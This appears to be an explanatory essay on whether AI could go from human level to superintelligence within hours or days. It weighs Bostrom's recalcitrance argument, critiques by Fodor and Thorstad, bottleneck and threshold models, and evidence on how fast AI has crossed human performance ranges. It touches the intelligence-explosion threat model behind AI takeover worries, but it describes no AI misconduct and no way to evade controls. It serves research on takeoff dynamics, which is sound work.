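# Could a limiting part of an AI system improve within hours or days?

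## What is the claim about hours or days, and why is it disputed?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. The shortest estimates usually rely on a feedback loop in which a machine that is good at designing AI builds one that is even better at it, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

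The best-known analysis of how fast the loop might run is the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom measures the "takeoff" from when a machine matches an ordinary human adult who has the usual tools and information to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined ability of all humanity. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The takeoff does not include the time needed to reach human level, so a person could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect a fast takeoff.

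The speed of takeoff matters because it determines who has time to react. Governments could try one policy after another during a slow takeoff, but would have to rely on existing preparations during a fast one. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor (2018) reconstructs the argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a chain of premises. One premise is that some superintelligent system would probably gain an advantage that no rival or state could check, and rapid takeoff is the main support for it.

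Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but he does not commit to a takeoff within hours or rule out a slow one. He also grants that history offers no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom puts the problem in one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

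Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that engineers or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a more recalcitrant system improves less per unit of effort.

Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale. Its builders put in 10 units of effort a day, and each extra point takes 5 units. The score rises by 2 points a day, so it doubles in 50 days at that pace. For it to double in half a day, effort would have to rise a hundredfold, or recalcitrance (the effort needed per point) would have to fall to a hundredth, or effort would have to rise tenfold while recalcitrance fell to a tenth.

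The numbers are necessarily invented. Bostrom himself calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and Benthall (2017) complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that the book never provides the units. This is a real gap in a claim about hours. In the simplest case of self-improvement, the system supplies all its own optimization power and recalcitrance stays constant, so growth is exponential. But the equation doesn't determine whether its constant is one day, which gives a doubling time of 17 hours, or one year, which gives a doubling time of eight months.

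Bostrom writes that doubling might take "mere seconds" in some scenarios, where better algorithms or an overhang let growth run at electronic speed. An overhang is a stock of unused hardware, data or technique that a new system could exploit at once. His worked example is slower. He assumes that capability has been doubling every 18 months under constant human effort, and that the system gets easier to improve as its capability rises. Once the system contributes as much to its own improvement as its builders do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months. By his definitions this is a moderate takeoff, although the climb from a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain takes only about a week.

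Benthall considers the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence because the easy improvements are made first. Growth is then linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Bostrom mentions diminishing returns of this kind, but in his two worked examples recalcitrance is either constant or falling.

### Two subsystems, and Fodor's objection

One of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that recalcitrance could be very low involves a system with two parts, one that holds specialised techniques for particular kinds of problem and one that does general-purpose reasoning. The system performs as well as whichever part produces the better solution, so the general part contributes nothing while it is worse than the specialised part.

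Now the builders apply a little effort to the general part, and it improves briskly. An observer who watches only the whole system sees no change and concludes that it is hard to improve. Then the general part overtakes the specialised one. From that moment the whole improves at the general part's pace, although nobody is working any harder. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has plummeted. With invented figures, where the general part gains 10 points per unit of time:

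| Time elapsed | Specialised part | General part | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| 16 | 100 | 180 | 180 |

The time column has no unit, and the reasoning holds whether it counts hours or years. The whole system could therefore go from no improvement to an 80% gain within eight hours or over eight years.

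Fodor raised essentially this objection in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018). He argues that a fast takeoff requires the general part to be able to make substantial gains in days or even hours, and that Bostrom gives no reason to think it could. He concludes that the argument "assumes what it is trying to prove". Fodor makes the same charge of circularity against Bostrom's other arguments for speed, including those from overhangs and from a single missing insight.

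The charge of circularity is fair when someone counts the argument as evidence that a takeoff would last days, but not when the argument serves as a warning that appearances can mislead. Bostrom wrote "brisk", not "within hours", and he offered the case as something that could happen. It does establish that little improvement in a whole system over a long period is poor evidence that its future gains will be slow. A participant in the online reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide to this chapter, pointed out that the argument explains how low recalcitrance might be mistaken for high recalcitrance, but not how low recalcitrance would come about.

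The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reaches much the same verdict and classes the argument as a restatement of the "core hope" behind the intelligence explosion. His version adds a step that Bostrom's passage doesn't include, in which the system applies its general reasoning to improving itself. The added step makes the story more explosive, but still provides no evidence about speed.

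An argument about distance is incomplete in a similar way. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI might cross it in a month or so. Fodor answers that we can't infer anything about the time needed from the fact that the distance is short. One reader of his essay thought this went too far, because any sensible measure of distance in intelligence should be somewhat related to the time needed to cover it. That seems right, but we would still need to know the speed to work out the time.

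### What a non-circular argument would need

*Superintelligence 6* lays out Bostrom's reasoning in ten numbered steps and marks the assumptions that the chapter leaves unstated. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the point where the system drives most of its own improvement and superintelligence. Even if every assumption is granted, the conclusion is only that human-level AI would become superintelligent "within minutes to years". Further evidence is needed to support the fast end of that range.

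Evidence for the claim would first identify the limiting part, meaning the component of an AI system, or the stage in building it, that holds back the performance or progress of the whole. It would then show that this part can make large gains in hours or days, based on measurements or on a mechanism whose steps take a known time. It would also have to show that the gains improve the whole system before another slow part becomes the limit, and that they continue for long enough to matter.

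A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, makes another argument, based on research output rather than any measure of intelligence. If AI lowers the cost of research quickly enough, effective research could grow faster than the problems get harder, and progress would accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence required more research than the last. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when AI improves its own algorithms and data while the hardware stays fixed. They express the balance between research growth and rising difficulty as the returns to research effort, or r. AI-driven research speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, as ideas get harder to find. This argument is better than the two-subsystems one because people can try to measure r, but r only determines whether progress accelerates, not whether the first doubling takes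 a day or a year.

People also disagree about how much evidence the claim needs. Thorstad treats sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence as an extraordinary claim that needs strong support before it deserves much credence. The same commenter doubts that it is so extraordinary, given analyses in which the world economy's growth has accelerated over the long run. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asks a weaker question, whether AI could become a major or dominant actor within days or weeks, and places such scenarios "within the range of plausibility". Part of his reason is that nobody has established a meaningful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability, which leaves such scenarios possible but doesn't make them likely.

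### Parts, stages and rates

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how quickly a part of an AI system can improve with how quickly developers can finish a stage of building the next version. A part belongs to the running product, while a stage must be completed before a new version exists. Developers of current models begin with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training, which is usually shorter, then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers often then add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working without changing the model itself. The scaffold is a part, so a weak one limits what the system can do today, whereas slow pretraining delays the next system. Bostrom's two subsystems are both parts, so even if one of them could improve overnight, the next model might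 still have to wait for months of training.

Learning with a fixed design is also different from getting a better design. A system may absorb a lot of data quickly, but Fodor argues that the relevant interval is the time between producing one version of the AI and producing the next, more capable one. A reader of his essay made a similar point by quoting the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who observes that machine-learning systems often go from very poor to very good within days of training. Christiano considers this almost irrelevant to takeoff speed and thinks the finished system should instead be compared with its predecessors.

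A quick gain is also different from a sustained rate of improvement. Thorstad illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. One well-known model fitted to the trend in 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026, but current projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Fast growth over one period does not show how far the growth will go. Some readers of *Summary* replied that a few days of explosive growth would be enough to leave humans behind. They are right that the period could be short, but it would still have to include many doublings in a row.

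Two measures of time help to keep these matters apart. Doubling time is the time in which a chosen measure of capability or efficiency doubles. Generation time is the time taken by one full round of improvement, from an AI system to the better version it helps to build. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this second quantity is pivotal and that earlier work neglected it. If every round multiplies capability by the same factor m, then

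doubling time = generation time × (ln 2 / ln m)

If each round brings a 10% gain, each doubling takes a little over seven rounds. With 30-day rounds, that is about seven months.

The claim also depends on how intelligence is measured. Fodor objects that Bostrom's equation needs intelligence to be a single quantity, whereas human ability looks more like a bundle of separate skills. A reader replied that an AI could improve at several skills at once. That is true, but anyone making the claim would then have to specify which skills and by how much. Researchers often use narrower measures that have units, such as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. However, doubling effective compute does not necessarily double anything a user would recognise as intelligence.

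On any such measure, one doubling is a reasonable threshold for a substantial gain, but it is far short of a takeoff. The advocates whom Thorstad cites have in mind machines a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Taken literally, a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain is about seven to ten doublings. Ten doublings in a week would require one every 17 hours on average. If each round of improvement brought a 10% gain, it would have to finish in a little over two hours.

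## Must one part improve fast for the whole system to jump?

A part of an AI system may improve much faster or slower than the system as a whole. How much its speed matters depends on how the parts combine. A system might perform as well as its best part, or only as well as its worst. It might need a long series of steps to go right, or it might start growing only once some quantity passes a critical value. The last two cases matter most here, because in them slow progress in a part can produce a striking change in the whole.

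### The best part sets the level

Bostrom's two-subsystem example works this way, and it looks different once the parts have growth rates in years. Suppose the specialised part scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, while the general part scores 10 and doubles every year. They meet after t years, where

100 × 1.05^t = 10 × 2^t

so t = ln 10 / ln(2/1.05), or about 3.6 years. Both parts then score about 119. Until that point the whole system has been growing at a pace that would take 14 years to double it. Afterwards it doubles every year. That is a sharp change in the growth rate, but a day after the crossing the system is only 0.2% better than it was at the crossing, and a week after it is 1.3% better.

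The whole system could double daily only if its general part did too. At a constant rate, that part would have climbed from 10 to 100 in a little over three days, and a month before the crossing it would have been at about a billionth of its crossing level. So either the builders created the general part in the few weeks before the crossing, or something sped up its improvement shortly before it took over. Anyone who expects a takeoff in days has to explain which of these would happen and why.

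Katja Grace, who led the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6*, objected that Bostrom's example shows only how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high. In the figures above, the general part is as easy to improve in the first year as in the fifth, and only the whole system seems hard to improve. A developer who tested the general part separately would have recorded scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and could have predicted the crossing well in advance.

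The change would also be more gradual in a system that does many kinds of work. If the specialised part scores 25 on some tasks and 400 on others, a general part that doubles yearly takes about four years to go from overtaking it on the first tasks to overtaking it on the last. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, makes a similar point about machines and people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The gap between human and machine differs from task to task, so machines don't overtake people at a single moment.

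### The weakest part sets the limit

Suppose two parts score 10 and 40, and the whole system performs only as well as the weaker one. Raising the first part a hundredfold, to 1,000, lifts the whole only fourfold, to 40. If the first part doubles every day, it reaches 40 after two days, then takes another 4.6 days to reach 1,000 without improving the whole any further. A fast-improving part can therefore produce a jump within days, but the next weakest part limits the size of the jump. For the whole to improve a hundredfold, both parts would have to reach 1,000.

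A similar ceiling applies when the parts are activities that each take some of a person's time. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant search would save them only 0.5%. The technology writer Kevin Kelly applies the same reasoning to thought, and expects that if thinking became faster, slower processes would soon limit progress.

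In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor suggests that coordination between the parts could itself be a limit. A superintelligent system would need many specialised subsystems, and its builders would have to stop any of them from dominating the others or holding up the flow of information. He expects this to take a lot of trial and error. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how long each trial would take, and trials that run entirely in software could be quick.

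Benthall looks for the limiting parts of one ability, prediction. In his model, a system's predictions depend on how accurately it calculates, how fast it calculates, what data it has, and its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. By rewriting its own code, a system could make its calculations perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It could not intelligently improve its prior, because any good reason for changing it would have to come from data, and it could not get better data without interacting with the world.

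Benthall's argument is a good reason to doubt that a system could improve its predictions indefinitely by thinking alone, but it is weaker evidence about the first few days. A system that calculates a million times more slowly than its hardware allows could double its speed about 20 times before reaching that limit. Benthall also leaves open how hard it is to collect data, since that depends on the environment. A program can gather data about its own code much faster than about how patients respond to a drug.

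A weak part can also hide strengths elsewhere in the system. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine must reach a minimum standard in every relevant skill before it can replace a person, so the first machine to do so may be far better than people at some of them. Driverless cars, for example, might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for general use. Fixing the last weakness would then make all the other strengths usable at once.

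AI Impacts doubts that this happens often on a large scale. New technologies replace old ones all the time, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, because a driver can't borrow a computer's speed while still steering. So this kind of jump is possible, even if the last weak skill reaches the minimum standard slowly. Without such a standard, the whole rises with its weakest part. If the parts score 10 and 1,000 and the weaker one doubles every year, the whole takes 6.6 years to catch up with the stronger part.

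### Every step has to succeed

An AI system working on a long task may have to get hundreds of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is

success = p^n

For a task of 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 97.7% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing from 10% to 90%.

The success rate over n steps, p^n, depends on the error rate per step, e = 1 − p. When e is small, p^n is close to exp(−ne), so raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires ne to fall from about 2.303 to about 0.105. Dividing one by the other cancels n, so the error rate has to fall about 22-fold however long the task is. This approximation works well for long chains but not for very short ones. The exact figure is 21.6 for 100 steps, 19.6 for ten steps and 9 for a single step.

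A 22-fold cut is about four and a half halvings. If errors halve every four months, it takes about 18 months:

| Month | Error per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55% | 1% |
| 4 | 2.28% | 10% |
| 8 | 1.14% | 32% |
| 12 | 0.57% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.28% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.14% | 87% |
| 24 | 0.07% | 93% |

Someone who tried the system at the start and again a year later would find that it had gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding. That could well feel sudden, although the error rate fell at the same pace throughout. For the success rate to rise from 10% to 90% in a week, the error rate would have to halve every 38 hours. For the same rise in a day, it would have to halve every five and a half hours.

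Measured progress has taken months rather than hours or days. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months between 2023 and 2026. In the chain model, the feasible length doubles each time the error rate per step halves. At that pace, the success rate on a given task would take about 31 months to rise from 10% to 90%.

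Real systems can differ from the model by noticing and fixing their mistakes. Suppose developers add a checker that catches 95% of errors in time for the system to correct them. As soon as the checker works, the errors that still get through fall twentyfold, which is nearly the whole cut needed, even if the underlying model doesn't improve. How soon this sudden jump can happen depends on how long the checker takes to build. A second twentyfold cut would be hard, because it would mean catching 95% of the errors the first checker missed, and those are probably harder to spot.

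### Crossing a critical threshold

The standard example of a critical threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses it to introduce the question of whether AI could improve itself explosively. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

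Fermi's team raised k by slowly withdrawing a rod that absorbed neutrons. The neutron level rose and then settled after each six-inch pull, but it kept climbing after a final pull of twelve inches. By then k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

These figures are consistent. If each doubling takes two minutes, 28 minutes allows 14 doublings, or a 16,384-fold rise. This agrees with the factor of about 16,000 in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At k = 1.0006, one doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations, so each generation must last about a tenth of a second on average.

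That is slow for neutrons because about 0.6% of them emerge late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. Without those delayed neutrons, k would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky adds that if the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. That implies each generation would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

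So the same multiplication factor could produce a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second, depending only on the length of a generation. The rod's position determined whether growth started, and the generation time determined how fast it went. An AI system that improved itself by 0.06% in each day-long round would be above the threshold but would need more than three years to double.

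Yudkowsky stresses that he does not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy. He uses it to separate three views about what an AI gets back when it invests effort in improving itself:

- **Returns below the threshold.** Each extra gain needs exponentially more computing power, so w units of work produce a gain of only log w. With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the total only to 6.915.
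- **Returns slightly above it.** AI adds to a world economy that already grows exponentially. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Returns well above it, with short delays.** The AI rewrites its own software or gets access to more existing computers, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

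Only the last of these could plausibly produce a takeoff within days, and whether it would depends on how long the delays are and how large the returns are.

### Can slow progress have sudden effects?

Fodor complains that Bostrom assumed a fast-improving part without showing that one exists. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that a quantity can rise smoothly and still have an abrupt effect. For example, a little more uranium can move k, the average number of fissions each fission triggers, from just below 1 to just above it, so that the chain reaction grows instead of dying out. If AI has similar thresholds, a jump needs no fast-improving part, which would answer Fodor's complaint.

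We can test the reply with a simple formula. If an effect begins at one level of capability and is complete at a higher one, then

crossing time = width of the threshold / rate of progress

When progress is exponential, the width is the number of doublings between the two levels. For a measure that doubles every seven months, the crossing times are:

| Rise needed to complete the effect | Crossing time |
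|---|---|
| 0.33% | 1 day |
| 0.6% | less than 2 days |
| 10% | 29 days |
| 100% | 7 months |

The second row is about the margin in the reactor between the point where a chain reaction sustains itself and the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain it. Ordinary AI progress would cross a margin that narrow in less than two days, so the reply is right in principle. But for the crossing to take a single day, the whole effect would have to occur within a rise of about a third of one percent, and nobody has shown that any threshold in AI is that narrow. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that we don't know where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them.

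Users may see steady progress as a jump because it reaches them in separate releases. If a developer releases a version every three months while capability doubles every seven months, each version is about 35% better than the last. A single release could then cross any threshold that spans less than a 35% improvement. The change would seem to happen overnight, although the developer had worked on it for three months.

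The reply also covers only the start of a takeoff. After the system crosses the threshold, it has to keep improving, and the length of each round of improvement again determines how fast that happens. Growth in the reactor was fast because the neutron generations were already short.

The main evidence for a threshold in intelligence comes from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, but only humans have gone to the moon. If Anyone Builds It concludes that a modest increase in the same ingredients can produce a huge difference in ability, and suggests that something similar could happen with AI. It also notes that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, measured by their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). That is a doubling about every five months, so a three- or fourfold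 increase would take about seven to ten months. At that rate, AI would not cross the chimpanzee–human gap in days, even if model size corresponded exactly to brain size.

AI Impacts questions whether evolution crossed a threshold at all. Evolution did not select for rocket building, so the sudden appearance of that skill does not show that the traits it did select for improved suddenly. Humans may also have succeeded more because of language and shared knowledge than because of individual brainpower. If so, current AI systems have much less to gain from acquiring language and shared knowledge, since they learn from human writing from the start.

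There is also an economic reason to expect fewer abrupt changes in value for money than in technical performance. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. The jump in value for money would be small, but the jump in bullet speed could be large. This suggests that AI developers who can see a valuable threshold ahead will put more effort into reaching it, which makes the crossing faster but less surprising.

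### Is the human range narrow enough to cross in days?

Yudkowsky's comparison of a dull person with Einstein implies that the range of human intelligence is narrow. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, sets out the case for this claim. The gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by the amount of evolution it took, the number of neurons or the differences in brain structure.

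Under the crossing-time formula, a narrow human range can mean a quick crossing. Suppose AI took ten years to cover the distance from mouse to chimpanzee, and the human range is a hundredth as wide. At a constant rate, AI would cross it in about five weeks, close to Yudkowsky's month. This supports a reader's point to Fodor that distance should have some bearing on time. But the calculation holds only if AI progresses at a steady rate on the same scale that makes the human range look narrow. Neuron counts and evolutionary effort describe how brains came about, and developers may find different things difficult.

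Evidence from individual skills such as chess suggests that the range of human ability is wide. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating every human. Human chess ratings run from about 800 to 2,882. The rating formula favors the stronger player by ten to one when the gap is 400 points, and by more than 100,000 to one across the full range. Computers would have had to improve about 2,500 times faster than they did to cross that range in a week.

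Other skills took less time, but still years. The same progress took about 38 years in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and more than 30 in the board game Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). For recognising objects in photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

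Programs for a single game are an imperfect guide to general-purpose models, which have moved through the range of human ability faster. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combines many technical and scientific tests into one scale. On that scale, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. The analysis, which uses sparse data on human scores, forecast that models would match top performers by October 2027. Even if they did so a year earlier, going from average to top would have taken about four years.

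Progress on individual tests is faster still. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that models now reach top scores within months on some tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. These times for crossing the human range are far shorter than the decades that chess took, so the old games do not set a limit on how fast AI can improve. But they are still much longer than days, and they reflect a succession of new models rather than one system improving rapidly.

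## Could a single missing idea remove the limit within days?

Chess programs took decades to cross the human range and recent models have taken years, but in both cases developers were improving many things at once. The last obstacle to a takeoff might instead be a single idea that nobody has had yet, with everything else already in place. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if programmers take long enough to find one key insight, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" once they do.

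A longer delay leads to a larger jump because developers keep improving everything else in the meantime. Suppose the other parts of the system double in quality every year, while the missing one holds the whole at a fixed level. After t years, the other parts could support 2^t times the system's actual performance. After ten years, supplying a missing part as good as the rest would immediately improve the system about a thousandfold.

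A related argument compares AI to a gearbox with one gear missing, which may not turn at all until a mechanic fits that gear, and then runs normally. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in If Anyone Builds It. They suggest that human intelligence may have needed a mix of factors that all had to be good enough before they worked together. They add that today's AI may lack long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and that something might "click" once developers fix those. They can imagine a dozen candidates for the missing piece, but they also allow that AI might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of research.

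Having a dozen candidates for the missing piece makes a jump more likely only if any one of them would be enough. As an invented example, suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding each candidate in any given year. If any one is enough, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one in the first year. If they need all twelve, they have a 0.6% chance of finding them all within ten years.

The gear comparison also fits current AI badly, because current AI already works well enough to write software and prove theorems. Scaffolds already give models a crude form of memory, so better memory would strengthen a weak part rather than supply a missing one. The system would improve only until the next weakest part limited it.

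### Why first versions are usually weak

Fodor finds it "grossly implausible" that one insight would be enough. He argues that human intelligence is complex and has many sides, and that AI research has advanced slowly but steadily for 60 years. One of his readers instead remembered progress as "quite jumpy at times". The argument from complexity is also weaker than it looks, because a simple method can produce complicated behaviour.

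AI Impacts considers the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and some people think the mental moves needed for Go are nearly all that a large class of other tasks requires. If researchers haven't found the algorithm yet, finding it could produce a jump. If deep learning is already that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. It would take the argument more seriously if there were good reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

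Katja Grace, who started this collection of arguments, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she did not find any of the arguments for a jump very compelling. But she knew that many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability, so she concluded that she was probably missing something.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), as quoted by a commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Paul Christiano argues that worse versions usually come before good ones, even where there is some reason to expect a jump. He knows of no really good example of a key insight that suddenly made something important work. He says people almost always either discovered the insight long before they needed it or started with a weak version and improved it over a long period.

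AI Impacts makes a similar point about copying. A developer can copy a new program onto a million machines at once, but those machines usually already run something only slightly worse. For example, a better audio player spreads easily, but it replaces players that were nearly as good. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

How long an idea takes to deliver its full gain depends heavily on how good the first working version is. For example, an idea might eventually make a system a hundred times better, with refinement doubling the system's performance every six months. If the first version brings a 30% improvement, the full gain takes just over three years. If it brings a fiftyfold improvement, the rest takes six months. The whole gain arrives within days only if the first version already delivers nearly all of it, or if refinement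 is extremely fast. Fodor's question of why anyone should expect such speed applies again to the second possibility.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, the best rating for chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. The group found that single advances worth more than about ten years are rare on measures that people naturally care about. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but its search was unfinished. It did not report how many technologies it had searched, so this interim count supports calling such jumps rare but can't be turned into a percentage.

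The count also leaves out measures that start from nothing. The number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI with the full range of human abilities might similarly "start high" on some new measure. AI Impacts doubts that this would matter much on its own, because an important new ability should also show up on some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

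Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case of a sudden jump. The other large jumps that AI Impacts had documented involved high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, none of which changed the world much. Christiano gives three reasons why nuclear weapons were different. Nuclear reactions release far more energy per unit of mass than chemical ones, with a natural gap between the two. A chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb. Energy density also matters a great deal in war. But AI Impacts finds no obvious jump in value for money, only in explosive power per unit of mass.

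The jump in explosive power came in a single morning, but it followed years of work. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first nuclear bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945, after a vast wartime project.

A base rate of jumps is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a part could improve within hours or days. Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate doesn't show how long the work behind it took. And a measure that doubled every day for a month would soon show no jumps, because daily doubling would have become the recent trend.

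The meaning of a ten-year jump also depends on how fast the field was already moving:

| Earlier rate of progress | Improvement worth ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.2-fold |
| 10% a year | 2.6-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 32-fold |
| Doubling every seven months | about 145,000-fold |

The last row uses the rate at which the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing. At that rate, a tenfold leap overnight would equal less than two years of past progress, so it would not count as a large jump by this standard, even though it is the kind of event people worry about. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single idea will overturn a trend, but a weaker reason to doubt that a fast-moving field will make large gains quickly.

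AI Impacts mentions one possible jump within AI itself. Some people told the group that AlphaZero, which learned several board games with the same method, was a jump in the ability to play a variety of games. The group had not checked whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure, and the jump would be less significant if nobody had.

### How long does it take AI to find an idea?

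The best recent evidence comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI made a series of discoveries in 2026. One concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which many variables must each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

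Models from two companies reportedly refuted a 27-year-old computer science hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, with no human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI's model produced its own refutation the same day. These accounts don't include when either search began, so it is unclear whether the searches took hours or weeks.

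Other searches have stated lengths. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and The Next Web reports that they ran for 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. The agents proved that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where it breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

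Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on a related problem for almost a year, with extensive help from AI, before a breakthrough on August 15, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Comparing the two times doesn't isolate the effect of using so many agents, because OpenAI also had a more capable model and started after hearing rumours that others had solved two problems of similar fame. Still, OpenAI's work took 88 hours, which is less than four days.

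In a smaller search that took a day and a half, Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Anthropic says Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to try again, and this time it coordinated about 60 subagents and succeeded.

The shortest times come from OpenAI's release of October 6. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model worked through about 4,000 open problems and used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and resolved 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important in mathematics. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes decades of human enquiry ending in one night.

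By AI Impacts' measure, that may well have been a very large jump in mathematics. If mathematicians had been solving three of the 500 problems a year, 90 solutions would equal 30 years of progress. But the jump was in an AI system's output, and the system itself took much longer to develop.

The three-hour average is also a poor guide to how long one particular idea would take. If each group of manuscripts counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. Someone who needs the missing piece of an AI system can't use solutions to other problems in its place. OpenAI could have tried much harder, so the success rate was not an upper limit. But at that level of effort, a few hours' search for a specific idea would probably fail.

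### How long does checking take?

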